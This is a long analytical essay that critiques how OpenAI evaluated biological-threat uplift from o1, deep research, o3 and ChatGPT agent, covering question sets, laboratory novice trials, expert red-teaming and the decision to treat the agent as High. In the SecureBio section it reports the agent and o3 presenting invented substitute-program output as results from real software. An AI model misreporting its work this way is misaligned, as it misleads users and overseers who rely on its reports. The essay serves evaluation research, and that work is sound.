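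Cloning Scenarios, which FutureHouse also made, was the only one of the three with a clear gap between o1-preview and experts. Its questions involve multi-step DNA work, and experts typically spend 10 to 60 minutes on each with specialised software. FutureHouse designed it to test whether models can assist professional biologists. Some biological threats don't involve this kind of DNA work, so a model could fail the test and still be useful to a novice.

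The score itself is also doubtful. o1-preview had no specialised software and had to solve each problem in one go, whereas a person could break the problem into parts. The test has only 41 questions, which gives a margin of error of about 15 points:

1.96 × √(0.394 × 0.606 ÷ 41) ≈ 0.15

Even the top of that range, 54%, is below the experts' 60%. But four of the five results OpenAI reported were exactly 39.4%, and Righetti wondered whether something had gone wrong with the measurement. The lack of software may matter less than it seems, because the US AI Safety Institute gave o1-preview and other models such software a month later and found no clear effect on this test.

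Righetti concluded that he could not tell whether o1-preview met the definition of High, and he doubted that OpenAI could either. He credited OpenAI with publishing enough for outsiders to check its reasoning, which he said other companies often did not do.

### Applying the conditions to later models

From the o1 card on, readers can judge whether a model failed by comparing its score with expert baselines. On most of the troubleshooting tests, the models came close to the typical human score or beat it. Only the open-ended version of ProtocolQA could still serve as a rule-out test for o1, deep research and ChatGPT agent alike. It is probably easier than guiding a novice through a real project, because each question describes the faulty result, whereas a novice would have to notice the fault and describe it accurately. The models also did badly on most of the computer tasks, but those failures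 rule out very little because a novice can use a website without a model's help.

The cards give no novice score for ProtocolQA, so it is less clear what should count as failing it. If a novice with a search engine could solve 5% of the problems, a model that solves 28% would be a great help, even though the median scientist solves 42%.

OpenAI's best reply is that a single clear failure is enough if the ability is indispensable. A long project will probably go wrong several times. Suppose it has five faults and a model has a 28% chance of suggesting the right remedy for each. The chance that its first suggestion is right all five times is about 0.2%. If the model makes three independent suggestions for each fault, and the novice can tell when a remedy has failed, the chance of fixing all five is still only about 10%.

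That reply is fairly convincing for deep research, which failed a relevant test by a wide margin, but less so for o1-preview, which had matched experts on the easier version of the same test. OpenAI applied the High safeguards to ChatGPT agent without claiming that the model had crossed the threshold, so it did not need the reply there.

A rule-out test also stops working as models improve. A later pre-release OpenAI model scored 52% on the full Virology Capabilities Test, and SecureBio found that it outperformed every expert who had taken the test. Developers then need harder tests or evidence from real laboratories.

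### The laboratory study at Los Alamos

In 2024, OpenAI announced plans to collect such evidence with Los Alamos National Laboratory. Their study would examine how models such as GPT-4o could help people with physical laboratory tasks through vision and voice, by measuring how well experts could carry out and troubleshoot a safe procedure. The laboratory explained that earlier experiments had tested written work, with models limited to text.

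The first published account, Los Alamos National Laboratory's *The science behind human-AI interactions in biological research* (July 2025), described work with non-experts and said the findings showed ways AI can uplift novices, but it gave no figures. The figures appeared that December, a year after the o1 card, in *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory*.

The participants were ten Los Alamos employees without laboratory experience. Five had the internet and o1, and five had only the internet. They attempted a common procedure that took three days, and anyone who failed on one day could not go on to the next. On the first attempt, one person in the internet group and three in the o1 group finished:

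Internet: 4/5 × 1/4 × 1/1 = 1/5

Internet and o1: 5/5 × 3/5 × 3/3 = 3/5

Multiplying the daily pass rates gives exactly the overall pass rate here, because each day's rate counts only the people who passed the day before. OpenAI's stage scores are not conditional in this way, because a model answers the questions on every stage regardless of how it did on the others.

The difference is much too small to establish uplift. If o1 had made no difference and the same four people would have finished anyway, random assignment would have put at least three of them in the o1 group about 26% of the time. After a second attempt, three people in the internet group and four in the o1 group had finished. Chemical analysis confirmed the intended product for two of the three in the internet group and three of the four in the o1 group. Staff also helped participants who got stuck, so the results don't show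 what either group could do without help.

The study did show a problem that a written test would probably miss. In early trials, volunteers used a version of ChatGPT with video and voice. They found it distracting, and it often told them to press a red button that their equipment didn't have. The researchers switched to o1 with text, which seemed to solve this, although users complained that its long answers slowed them down. The published figures therefore don't cover vision and voice, which had been central to the original plan.

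The researchers recommend dividing future procedures into segments, so that people can attempt each one even if they failed the one before. This would show where a model helps, but not how many people could complete the whole procedure unaided. They also consider laboratory studies too slow to repeat for every model release. They propose running large trials first, finding the points where AI helps, and building automated tests around those points. OpenAI instead wrote its questions before anyone had measured uplift in a laboratory.

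### A trial with 153 novices

The much larger laboratory trial that *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* summarises ran from June to August 2025. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), with Righetti among the senior authors, report it in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*. They recruited 153 novices, most of them undergraduates, and randomly assigned 76 to use the internet alone and 77 to use the internet plus models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. The models included o3 and, from August, GPT-5, and their safety classifiers were off.

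Participants had 39 four-hour sessions to complete five tasks using harmless materials. They received goals but no instructions, and had to choose supplies from a list that included irrelevant ones. Assessors did not know which group had produced the results. The main measure was how many participants completed three core tasks, which together model the laboratory work of making a virus. *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?*, a summary by Active Site, the nonprofit that ran the trial, gives the success rates for each task.

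| Task | Internet | Internet and AI |
|---|---|---|
| Measuring small volumes | 78% | 82% |
| Growing cells (core) | 55% | 69% |
| Assembling DNA (core) | 18% | 16% |
| Producing a harmless virus (core) | 12% | 18% |
| Measuring RNA | 7% | 10% |
| All three core tasks | 6.6% | 5.2% |

Five people in the internet group completed the core tasks, compared with four in the AI group. So few people finished that the result is compatible with AI cutting the internet group's 6.6% success rate to a quarter of that level or multiplying it by 2.6, to about 17%. If AI had doubled the odds of finishing, a trial of this size would have detected the effect only about 36% of the time.

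Hong and colleagues pooled all five tasks in a statistical model and estimated that AI makes success at a typical task of this kind about 1.4 times as likely, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62. They chose this analysis after seeing how few people had finished, so it is weaker evidence than a planned comparison. But the AI group also got further through the steps of each task and succeeded at growing cells about six days sooner, so a modest benefit seems more likely than none.

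### Checking the multiplication against real people

The trial also allows a rare check on whether success rates for separate stages predict success at the whole. If the core tasks were independent, the chances of completing all three would be:

Internet: 0.55 × 0.18 × 0.12 ≈ 0.012

Internet and AI: 0.69 × 0.16 × 0.18 ≈ 0.020

The real figures were several times higher than predicted, at 6.6% for the group without AI and 5.2% for the AI group, which did slightly worse although it had been predicted to do better. Part of the difference comes from the trial's design, because participants could attempt virus production only after succeeding at growing cells. Leaving the cell-growing rate out of the calculation to account for this raises the predictions to about 2% and 3%, which are still too low. The rest of the difference probably arose because the same able people tended to succeed at several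 tasks, though with only nine finishers, chance may have played a part.

Hong and colleagues had tried to allow for such connections when they planned the trial. From pilot work, they assumed that people with only the internet would succeed at the three core tasks 53%, 58.5% and 42% of the time. If the tasks were independent, the chance of completing all three would be 13%. They assumed a moderate correlation between two of the tasks, which raised the chance to 18.8%, nearly three times the rate observed in the trial.

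The main problem was the assumed success rates, not the correlation. The assumed rate for growing cells was almost exactly right, but people succeeded at the other two tasks less than a third as often as expected. Researchers with pilot data were this wrong about novices, so estimates based on written answers could easily be worse.

### Why good answers may not become laboratory success

Novices may not recognise a bad answer or know what to ask next. Joe Torres, a senior author of the trial, told Hindustan Times that models would often "rapidly produce answers that looked plausible but were wrong". Participants with AI requested supplies for assembling DNA sooner than those without it, but chose the right ones at a similar rate. Those who used the models most were not significantly better at growing cells. Both groups rated YouTube more helpful than any single model, perhaps because some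 techniques are easier to learn by watching.

These results support OpenAI's 2024 conclusion more strongly than its own tests did. If models from mid-2025 gave most novices only modest help in a laboratory, o1 probably gave no more. But five novices completed the core tasks using only the internet, so the trial does not show that hands-on skill is an absolute barrier.

The trial also covered only part of the pathway. Participants did not have to obtain materials or set up a laboratory, they did the tasks separately instead of as one project, and no task corresponded to formulation or release. Hong and colleagues warn against treating the result as an estimate of the worst case. An average over 77 people is weak evidence of how well a rare novice who is unusually good at using AI could do, and later models may help more.

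Newer studies do not establish whether a model's performance on written tasks carries over to physical work. The review *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* reports that current models can accurately guide a user through a demanding virology procedure, but a novice may still be unable to follow the guidance. Reflection, the developer of Beam, has begun its own laboratory trials, but they are at an early stage, according to the *Beam Model Technical Report*.

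A novice may also need less hands-on skill if another person or a machine does the laboratory work. In OpenAI's own laboratory research, GPT-5 proposed improvements to a procedure, and Axios' *GPT-5 demonstrates ability to do novel lab work* (2025) reports that human scientists carried them out and returned the results. Because scientists did the work, this is little evidence about novices. In *ABC-Bench* (2026), a set of tests in which models use biological software, leading models matched or exceeded experts, and o4-mini wrote instructions with which a laboratory robot successfully assembled DNA. Someone still had to supply and prepare the robot, but OpenAI's argument that models cannot replace hands-on skill is weaker for any step that a machine can perform.

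## Asking experts and novices directly

Laboratory trials take too long to repeat for every release. OpenAI could go beyond its question sets more quickly by letting people use a model and finding out how much it helped them. It asked experts to judge the help that o1, deep research and ChatGPT agent gave. It also tested whether novices did better on written quizzes with ChatGPT agent than without it.

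Ho and Berg estimate that closed-ended, automatically graded questions make up about half of OpenAI's biological risk evaluations. They find the other kinds hard to interpret because developers publish too little about them. But Vaccaro, Song and colleagues (2026) argue in *Evaluating Human-AI Safety* that safety research should focus on tests with people that measure harmful uplift. In the cards for these three models, only the novice quizzes measured uplift by comparing people who had the model with people who did not.

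### Experts' ratings of novel threats

OpenAI asked Signature Science, an organisation that does national security work in the life sciences, to test whether a model could help design a new threat. Its experts invented scenarios, worked through them with a version of the model without safety training, and rated the conversations against the Preparedness Framework's thresholds.

| Model | Scenarios | Low | Medium | High | Critical |
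|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| o1 | 34 | 12 | 22 | 0 | 0 |
| Deep research | 31 | Not published | Not published | 0 | 0 |
| ChatGPT agent | Not published | Not published | Not published | Not published | 0 |

The 22 Medium ratings for o1 are hard to interpret. Under the 2023 framework, Medium applied only to known threats, and OpenAI does not explain what the rating meant for a scenario about a novel threat. The experts may have used it when o1 was useful but contributed nothing new. That would fit their overall finding that o1 summarised published work effectively but gave no significant help in designing threats that were both novel and feasible.

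The absence of High ratings is reassuring, but 34 scenarios are not many. Suppose o1 could give High-level help in 8.4% of all the scenarios that an expert might try, or about one in twelve. A random sample of 34 would still contain none of them about 5% of the time:

(1 − 0.084)³⁴ ≈ 0.05

These scenarios were not a random sample, and the experts may have deliberately chosen the most worrying ones, which would make the result stronger.

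In the same card, OpenAI gives a fuller account of a similar exercise on nuclear and radiological weapons. It trained nine experts on the risk thresholds and gave them a 20-question quiz to check that they understood them. Other experts reviewed any conversation rated High or above. Four of the 42 conversations initially got a High rating, and the reviewers lowered all four, so even trained experts disagreed about nearly a tenth of the conversations. This kind of review can only correct ratings that are too high, because OpenAI mentions no second look at conversations rated Low or Medium. It mentions neither training nor second reviews for the Signature Science sessions, so readers can't tell how consistent those ratings were.

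In February 2025, the experts found deep research meaningfully better than o1 at coming up with ideas. According to OpenAI, they thought o1 was good at gathering relevant knowledge, while deep research could also connect knowledge from separate sources and apply it in new ways. Deep research still gave no answers that they considered both novel and technically feasible. Without the split between Low and Medium, readers can't tell whether the better ideas moved any scenarios up a level.

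For ChatGPT agent, OpenAI reports only that the experts rated nothing Critical. This may be because version 2 of the framework now counts help with novel threats only towards the Critical threshold. The experts' conclusion also became narrower. With o1, they found no significant help in designing "novel and feasible threats". With ChatGPT agent, they found none in designing "novel, feasible, and dangerous threats". Unlike the o1 conclusion, this could still be true if the model significantly helped an expert design a feasible new threat that was not very dangerous.

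All these sessions tested what a model could do for an expert. For deep research, OpenAI also asked different experts about novices. These experts looked at the test results, used the model briefly and concluded that "the average novice would not be fully enabled" to create a biological threat. That would be true even if the model fully enabled one novice in ten, or got the average novice most of the way to creating a threat.

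### SecureBio's tests of ChatGPT agent

Eight members of SecureBio's AI group tested a helpful-only version of ChatGPT agent by hand. They concluded that it was roughly as capable as o3 on most tasks but better on those that require finding and combining many sources. To look for new abilities, they mainly chose "hard" questions, which o3 had answered correctly at most three times in ten, and "control" questions, which o3 and other leading models always got right.

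| Test | What SecureBio used | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Virology Capabilities Test | 15 hard and 10 control questions | Same as o3 |
| Tests on human pathogens and molecular biology | 5 hard and 5 control questions from each | Below o3, after the product changed |
| World-Class Biology | 10 questions that depend on searching the literature | 4 correct, against an average of 1.5 for o3 |
| DNA fragment design | A programming task | Perfect in nearly every run |
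| Acquisition | A computer task | Partly successful |
| Biological design software | A computer task | Failed |

The scores on human pathogens and molecular biology are weak evidence of the agent's ability, because they come from the period when it had stopped running long chains of searches.

World-Class Biology provides the clearest evidence of improvement: the agent got four of the ten questions right, while o3 averaged 1.5. An agent no better than o3, with a 15% chance on each question, would get at least four right only about 5% of the time. The improvement is therefore probably real, but its size is uncertain, because four out of ten is compatible with a true success rate anywhere from 12% to 74%. OpenAI also does not say whether o3 could search the web during its test. If it could not, some of the difference came from web access rather than a better model.

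OpenAI summarizes this result too broadly when it says that the agent outperformed earlier models "in the World-Class Biology evaluation". SecureBio used only ten questions, which it had picked because o3 usually failed them and because they rely on literature searches. Any model whose weaknesses differ from o3's would have an advantage on questions chosen this way. Later OpenAI models have kept improving on the test, which covers knowledge that only a handful of specialists have. In SecureBio's *GPT-5.6 Sol Pre-Release Testing Report*, GPT-5.6 Sol scored 68%, about nine points above GPT-5.5.

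The computer tasks gave mixed results. On the acquisition task, the agent got past an error that had usually stopped earlier models. When it could not install the biological design software, it wrote substitute programs and presented their output as results from the real software. o3 had done the same after similar failures. An expert might notice the substitution, but a novice could spend weeks on work based on the invented results.

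Two SecureBio virologists, with six and ten years' experience of dangerous human viruses, also questioned the agent for about ten hours. It gave more accurate citations than earlier models and made obscure publications easier to find. The virologists could also combine background knowledge, experimental design and practical help in a single session, which they thought gave a clearer path to harm. OpenAI's stage questions can't measure the effect of combining them. SecureBio concluded that the agent had some "qualitatively new capabilities" that would be particularly useful to an attacker.

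Finding that the agent was about as capable as o3 is reassuring only if o3 was safe. *ChatGPT Agent evals and safeguards*, an outside review of the card, disputes that it was. It points out that o3 outscored 94% of expert virologists on questions in their own specialities, and that OpenAI has never explained why it thinks o3 gives no meaningful uplift. The review also finds it very unclear which results would have concerned OpenAI. On this view, the comparison shows that capability changed little between April and July 2025, but not how dangerous either model was.

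SecureBio is outside OpenAI but not disinterested. It supplied OpenAI's virology questions, and it says in its review of 2025 that it carried out evaluation projects for AI developers and licensed its tests to several of them. There is no sign that this softened its findings, which include some of the most uncomfortable in the card. Still, OpenAI published SecureBio's account in its own document, so readers see only what OpenAI chose to include.

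### Seven experts and the persistent novice

OpenAI also invited seven experts in biosafety and biosecurity to spend three to five hours each with a helpful-only version of ChatGPT agent. In a survey afterwards, they scored its performance, compared it with other models and resources, and judged how much it would help people with different levels of training. These sessions were much shorter than the week six experts had spent with o1.

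The experts thought the agent's answers on biological knowledge, protocols and troubleshooting were on average as good as a specialist's. The agent did worse when it had to carry out tasks itself, partly because of incomplete responses and technical glitches. The scores averaged about 7.7 on a scale from 1 to 10. OpenAI calls this "an average success rate", but it is an average rating, not the share of tasks that succeeded. The average covers only the tasks the experts chose to attempt, and OpenAI gives no comparable rating for o3 or for a search engine.

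The experts expected the agent to help graduate students and researchers from neighbouring fields most, because these people already have practical skills and can judge its answers. It might reduce days of their research to minutes. Someone like an undergraduate with some knowledge of biology would still need laboratory skills and critical judgement. The agent also made mistakes that the experts thought could set back even a semi-experienced person by months and cost thousands of dollars.

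Mistakes on that scale would probably put off many people, but not everyone. The experts warned that "the real threat comes when a resourceful novice is willing to persist". OpenAI assumed in its analysis that an attacker would use a model for weeks or months. A setback of a few months might therefore delay a determined person without stopping them, and a cost of a few thousand dollars would not stop an organised group.

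These are predictions, because none of the experts watched a novice use the agent. Novices did worse in the 153-person laboratory trial than its designers had expected, but experts might just as easily underestimate a novice who is unusually good at working with AI.

### Two quizzes for novices

OpenAI ran the quizzes in two waves. First, experienced testers without a background in biosafety tried them to check the method. Then a contractor recruited people with training in science, technology, engineering or mathematics, but not biology. Everyone had at least a day to get used to ChatGPT agent. Each person then took two 60-minute quizzes on different biological threats, one with search engines and other resources but no language model, and the other with the agent available. The quizzes required 10 to 15 long written answers, and graders gave partial credit for specific and complete ones.

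| Quiz | Without the agent | With the agent | Difference | Difference in standard deviations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 44.7% ± 4.3 (38 people) | 50.5% ± 7.9 (48 people) | +5.8 points | 0.26 |
| Second | 37.8% ± 7.4 (48 people) | 36.9% ± 9.7 (33 people) | −0.9 points | −0.03 |

OpenAI published the averages, their 95% margins of error and the group sizes, but not the last column. Readers can work it out, because a margin of error depends on how widely scores vary and how many people took the quiz. For the people who took the first quiz with the agent, the standard deviation is:

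(7.9 ÷ 1.96) × √48 ≈ 27.9 points

The same calculation gives 13.5 points for those who took it without the agent. Combining the two groups gives a standard deviation of about 22.7 points, and the second quiz has one of about 27.1. The effects are therefore:

First quiz: 5.8 ÷ 22.7 ≈ 0.26

Second quiz: −0.9 ÷ 27.1 ≈ −0.03

By convention, an effect size of 0.2 is small and 0.5 is medium. The agent was associated with a small improvement on the first quiz and practically no change on the second.

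### What p-values of 0.95 and 0.99 mean

OpenAI tested whether the agent's effect was greater than 0.6 standard deviations, which it had defined as large. It reported p-values of 0.95 for the first quiz and 0.99 for the second, and concluded that the agent "did not have a large effect". These high p-values are not strong evidence that the agent had no effect at all, because OpenAI tested only for a large one.

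If the true effect on the first quiz were 0.6, a study like this would find an effect of at least 0.26 about 95% of the time. The observed result was therefore unusually low for an agent that gives that much help, which is evidence against a large effect. This evidence is borderline for the first quiz, where a test for an effect below 0.6 gives a p-value of about 0.05, and fairly strong for the second.

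Smaller effects remain possible. On the first quiz, the data are compatible with a true difference of about −3 to +15 points, and 15 points is roughly 0.65 standard deviations. On the second, the range is about −13 to +11 points. If the agent raised scores by 0.3 standard deviations, a conventional test on groups of this size would detect the improvement only about 28% of the time.

The test OpenAI chose was also very unlikely to raise an alarm. To get a significant result on the first quiz, the people with the agent would have had to score about 22 points higher than those without it. Even if the true effect had been exactly 0.6, OpenAI would have got a significant result only 5% of the time. It made the study large enough to distinguish an effect of 0.6 from zero, but then tested whether the effect was above 0.6, which is much harder to show. For a safety decision, it would have made more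 sense to require the data to rule out the smallest effect that OpenAI would consider dangerous.

These calculations treat the groups as made up of different people, although each person took two quizzes. Judging by the group sizes, the people who took one quiz with the agent probably took the other without it. If so, averaging the two differences cancels out any general difference in ability between the groups. The average is about 2.5 points in the agent's favour, with a margin of error of about 7.6 points, so the agent might have raised scores by as much as 10 points. OpenAI could produce a more precise estimate from each person's two scores, but it has not published them. From OpenAI's description, it also seems that everyone used the agent on the later of their two quizzes, so practice or tiredness could have affected the comparison.

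An important difference on the first quiz may not show in the averages. Scores varied about twice as much with the agent as without it. If scores followed a bell curve, about one person in five would score above 75% with the agent, compared with about one in 80 without it. The second quiz shows no such difference, and the small spread among people without the agent on the first quiz may have been due to chance. A count of high scorers, like the one in OpenAI's 2024 study, would help show whether the agent enabled a few novices to do very well.

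### Safeguards and the novices' scores

The novices used an early version of the product, with safety training and early versions of the filters that block dangerous answers. The quizzes therefore measured how much help people could get from the protected product, not from a helpful-only version.

Refusals can hide much of what a model knows. In a later assessment, SecureBio reported that two other models refused between 35% and 90% of the questions on its human pathogen and molecular biology tests. After it corrected for refusals, both did better than the OpenAI model it was assessing. OpenAI does not report how often the agent refused the novices' questions, so outsiders cannot tell how much of the near-zero effect was due to the safeguards. OpenAI classified the quizzes as a test of safeguards and cited them as evidence that users could not piece together dangerous information a little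 at a time.

Time may also have limited the novices. They had an hour for 10 to 15 answers, or four to six minutes each, which is very little for an agent whose main strength is long searches across many sources. A real attacker could let the agent run for hours and ask follow-up questions for months.

Language models helped more in the computer-based study of 57 novices. Accuracy rose from 5% to 17%, according to *Novice Uplift?*, a critical commentary. That gain of 12 points is about twice the gain on OpenAI's first quiz, though the tasks were different. *Novice Uplift?* argues that the headline figure, a roughly fourfold improvement, overstates the result because people with models still got most answers wrong. It adds that the only task that tested dual-use abilities (those with both civilian and military uses) gave the least precise results.

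Only experts used the version of ChatGPT agent without refusals, while novices used the version with safeguards. OpenAI's evidence therefore lacks a test of novices using the model without refusals, which is the case the High threshold concerns. OpenAI had included such a group in its trial of GPT-4o a year earlier.

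## Deciding on High: from o1 to ChatGPT agent

On 17 July 2025, OpenAI decided to treat ChatGPT agent as High in biology without having tested novices on a version that did not refuse. Seven months earlier, it had concluded that o1 did not enable non-experts to create a biological threat. Over those months, OpenAI's stated reasons changed much more than most of the published scores did.

| Model | Level | OpenAI's conclusion about experts | OpenAI's conclusion about novices |
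|---|---|---|---|
| o1 | Medium | It can help them plan | It does not enable them, because models cannot replace hands-on skills |
| Deep research | Medium | It can help them plan | Models are "on the cusp" of helping meaningfully |
| o3 and o4-mini | Below High | They can help them plan | Models are "on the cusp" of helping meaningfully |
| ChatGPT agent | Treated as High | Direct help to experts is an additional concern | There is no definitive evidence of meaningful help |

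### Why o1 stayed at Medium

OpenAI's *o1 System Card* (2024) justified the Medium rating by reporting that o1 could help experts with the operational planning of a known biological threat. It added that this ability might be a "leading indicator of future developments". OpenAI did not rate o1 higher because, it claimed, models cannot replace hands-on laboratory skills.

That claim is about language models in general and doesn't depend on o1's scores. A model that answered every question in the card perfectly still couldn't do laboratory work. If that inability were enough to keep a model below High, no model that only produces text could ever reach the threshold. OpenAI evidently did not take the claim that far, because it said in the same card that it was improving its safeguards to be ready before its models reached High.

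The Safety Advisory Group gave the release version of o1 the same rating as the version without safety training, even though the release version refused many of the dangerous questions. OpenAI said the group did this "to err on the side of caution". Because the rating was Medium, OpenAI could still release o1, but a High rating would have blocked the release. From April 2025, Version 2 of the Preparedness Framework separated a model's level from its safeguards, which made it much easier for OpenAI to use the High label.

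### "On the cusp" in February and April

In the deep research card, OpenAI repeated the finding about experts but left out the claim about hands-on skills. It wrote instead that several of its biology tests showed its models were "on the cusp" of meaningfully helping novices create known threats. It expected models to cross the High threshold "in the near future". OpenAI said it was investing more in safeguards and harder tests, and it urged others to prepare, for instance by improving the physical security of dangerous materials.

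OpenAI didn't specify which tests it meant. It probably didn't mean ProtocolQA, because deep research scored well below the median expert on that test. It more likely meant the long-form questions and the tacit knowledge set, on which deep research did better.

Neither test involves laboratory work, so neither shows that the hands-on barrier had weakened. OpenAI published no new evidence about that barrier between December and February and did not explain why it dropped the claim. It still made a similar argument about nuclear weapons in the deep research card, noting that fissile material is expensive, tightly controlled and hard to hide.

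Boaz Barak, a member of OpenAI's technical staff, explained the difference in July. *OpenAI warns that its new ChatGPT Agent has the ability to aid* (Nolan, 2025) quotes his argument that materials are less of an obstacle for biological threats than for nuclear ones, so security depends more on the "scarcity of knowledge and lab skills". He added that ChatGPT agent without safeguards could narrow the gap in knowledge. In the quoted remarks, he did not claim that it could narrow the gap in laboratory skills, the barrier OpenAI had relied on for o1.

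In April, OpenAI repeated the "on the cusp" passage almost word for word in the o3 and o4-mini card, although the Safety Advisory Group had placed both models below High. The phrase does not indicate how far a model is from the threshold, so readers can't tell whether o3 was closer to it than deep research had been or whether OpenAI had kept the old wording.

Outsiders may have had more evidence. OpenAI gave the US AI Safety Institute and the UK AI Security Institute early access to o3 and o4-mini, partly to test the models' biological capabilities. The card gives no results from either institute. It summarises tests by three other organisations, none of them on biology.

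### The June warning

A month before ChatGPT agent launched, OpenAI said more openly that it expected upcoming models to reach High, in its blog post *Preparing for future AI capabilities in biology* (18 June 2025). It committed to delaying a release, limiting who could use a model or switching off features if the risks required it. It also came closer to revising its reason for keeping o1 at Medium, writing that access to laboratories and sensitive materials was still a barrier but that "those barriers are not absolute". However, its earlier reason was about skill, not access.

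One of OpenAI's two reasons for acting early was that it thought it unacceptable to "wait and see whether a bio threat event occurs" before deciding on safeguards. Few people would disagree, but this leaves open the harder question of how much test evidence a company should require before it acts, since a company could wait for a convincing laboratory trial without waiting for an attack.

The other reason is a better answer to that question. OpenAI acknowledged that its assessments depend on "hard-to-test assumptions" about how someone would make a biological weapon and cannot definitively predict misuse. If so, a company that insisted on definitive evidence might never get it, however dangerous its models became. OpenAI was still paying for laboratory studies in which novices attempt harmless tasks, but it had begun introducing safeguards without waiting for the results.

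### The July argument, premise by premise

OpenAI explained the ChatGPT agent decision in a few sentences, which contain most of the following argument:

1. Earlier models were already close to the High threshold.
2. ChatGPT agent is somewhat more capable than they were.
3. Small gains can add up until a model crosses the threshold, even if each gain looks minor.
4. Introducing safeguards too early costs less than missing the crossing.

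OpenAI states the first three premises in the card. It only implies the fourth there, by deciding to take "a precautionary approach". It comes closer to stating the fourth in the June post, where it says it wanted to be proactive "given the stakes", but it does not compare the downsides in either document.

OpenAI treated ChatGPT agent as High in biology largely because it already believed its earlier models were close to the threshold, a belief it had supported only by referring to unnamed tests. The agent was a modest improvement over o3, and SecureBio found the two roughly equal on most biological tasks. In the same card, OpenAI also found little difference between them at hacking, but it left the agent below High in cybersecurity.

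The premise about small gains is sound as a point about measurement. Suppose two models score about 35% on the 108 questions in ProtocolQA. The margin of error on the difference between them is roughly:

1.96 × √(2 × 0.35 × 0.65 ÷ 108) ≈ 0.13

If each of four releases scored 4 points higher than the one before, no single gain would be distinguishable from chance, but the total gain of 16 points would be. A company that compared each release only with the previous one could miss that its models had crossed the High threshold.

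However, OpenAI wrote that steps like these "can move the model across" the threshold, not that they had. The published scores show limited cumulative gains. The highest ProtocolQA score was 28% in February, from deep research, and less than 42% in July, from ChatGPT agent. If OpenAI scored both in the same way, the gain over five months was under 14 points. Scores on the virology questions did not clearly improve after o1.

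Under version 2, the agent's level should strictly depend on its uplift over the tools of 2021, not on its improvement over o3. OpenAI had no such measurement for a version of the agent without refusals, which may be why it based its argument on the progress between its own models.

### The cost of acting too early

The implied premise about costs can be written as a simple calculation. Suppose that applying High safeguards to a model that doesn't need them costs 1 unit, through extra work and refusals that hinder legitimate biologists. Suppose also that releasing a High model without those safeguards causes 200 units of harm on average, and that the safeguards would prevent all of it. If *p* is the probability that the model has crossed the threshold, the safeguards are worth their cost when:

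*p* × 200 > 1

This holds for any probability above 0.5%. If the safeguards prevented only half the harm, the probability would have to exceed 1%. The numbers are invented, but any estimate in which missing a crossed threshold is far worse than taking an unnecessary precaution gives a similar result. OpenAI therefore did not need to show that ChatGPT agent was even probably High.

Nikki Teran, a technical consultant at NTI, a nonprofit that works on nuclear and biological threats, supports this reasoning. In *ChatGPT Agent Setting Industry Leading Example for Biosecurity Safeguards*, she writes that precaution without definitive evidence of risk is "essential for reducing risks associated with emerging technologies". She recommends OpenAI's approach to other developers but adds that the real test is how well the safeguards work in practice. She praises OpenAI for acting under uncertainty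 and does not examine whether the scores pointed to High.

The calculation justifies too much, because by the same reasoning OpenAI should also have treated deep research and o3 as High. OpenAI had already described both as belonging to a generation of models on the cusp of High, which presumably means that the probability was well above 1%.

### What "treated as High" means

OpenAI wrote that it would "treat this launch as High capability" and that it did not have "definitive evidence" that the model could meaningfully help a novice cause severe biological harm. It therefore applied the consequences of crossing the threshold without finding that the model had crossed it, which does not quite match any of the outcomes in version 2.

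Press coverage sometimes missed this distinction. Nolan first says the classification means that the model "can provide meaningful assistance" to novices, and only later reports that OpenAI had no definitive evidence of this. Teran writes, more precisely, that OpenAI believed there was a risk that the agent could do so. ChatGPT agent was OpenAI's first High model in biology, but that classification does not mean OpenAI's tests had shown that it could give novices such help.

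"No definitive evidence" would also be true whether the Safety Advisory Group thought there was a 5% or an 80% chance that the model was High. OpenAI gave no estimate. Barak's public comments suggest that he considered the danger substantial. He wrote that "the risk is very real" and that releasing the agent without comprehensive safeguards would have been "deeply irresponsible", though he also said the company could not be sure that the agent would enable a novice.

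Barak added that it "may have been true in 2024" that models only supply what a search engine could find. OpenAI's results from that year make this doubtful, since all six experts who used o1 for a week found it significantly useful beyond the internet. His statement that the idea was "definitely not true" by July 2025 is better supported, at least for experts. But a model can provide more than a search engine without meaningfully helping a novice to create a threat.

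Whether ChatGPT agent was treated as High or shown to be High makes less difference to its release, because the same safeguards follow either way. The more important change, according to an outside review of the card, is that OpenAI argued for the first time that a model was safe because of its safeguards. It had defended earlier releases on the ground that the models lacked the dangerous ability. If ChatGPT agent's safeguards failed, OpenAI could no longer rely on a finding that the model was below High.

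### The results that moved

ChatGPT agent did better than o3 mainly on tasks that involve finding and combining many sources. The clearest example is its lead on the ten World-Class Biology questions. SecureBio's testers also found it more accurate than o3 at identifying which courses of action would do the most harm for the least effort. This matters for the novice threshold because a novice would otherwise need an expert's help to choose a workable plan. But OpenAI reports this finding without giving a score or describing how the testers compared the models.

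The published text reports a clear change on only one of OpenAI's own four question sets, ProtocolQA, where the agent had the highest score. On the other three, OpenAI reports either no improvement or only that the agent and earlier models all passed the same mark.

None of these results crossed a published threshold for High. Models that OpenAI had rated Medium or lower had already passed every mark the agent passed.

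| Published mark | Did ChatGPT agent pass it? | Had an earlier model passed it? |
|---|---|---|
| Average human on the virology questions, 40% | Yes | Yes, GPT-4o, which OpenAI rated Low |
| 20% on each stage of the long-form questions | Yes | Yes, deep research, rated Medium |
| 80th percentile of experts on tacit knowledge, 63% | Yes | Yes, deep research, rated Medium |
| Median expert on ProtocolQA, 42% | No | Only o3, before OpenAI corrected its score |
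| Expert consensus on ProtocolQA, 54% | No | No |
| Expert consensus on tacit knowledge, 80% | No | No |

A reader could not predict from these six results alone that OpenAI would treat ChatGPT agent differently from deep research. The decision must have depended on the size of the scores, evidence outside the question sets (such as SecureBio's assessment), or a changed view of how much risk to accept.

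### Why was o3 not High?

If ChatGPT agent was much like o3, their different classifications are hard to reconcile. The card's outside reviewer doubts o3's classification and agrees that the agent might meaningfully help novices.

The ProtocolQA scores make the April decision look even stranger. OpenAI kept o3 below High when its reported score was just above the median expert's, then treated the agent as High although it scored below the median. OpenAI corrected o3's score only later, but the Safety Advisory Group may already have distrusted a lead of about one question.

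OpenAI can reply that a small improvement is enough to justify a change of level when a model is already near the threshold, since any threshold can separate two similar models. The agent had also become better at combining sources, which matters to an attacker.

OpenAI was also running early versions of its new safeguards on o3. In June, it said it had introduced them in many current models that remained below High. OpenAI therefore protected o3 and ChatGPT agent more similarly than one would expect from their labels.

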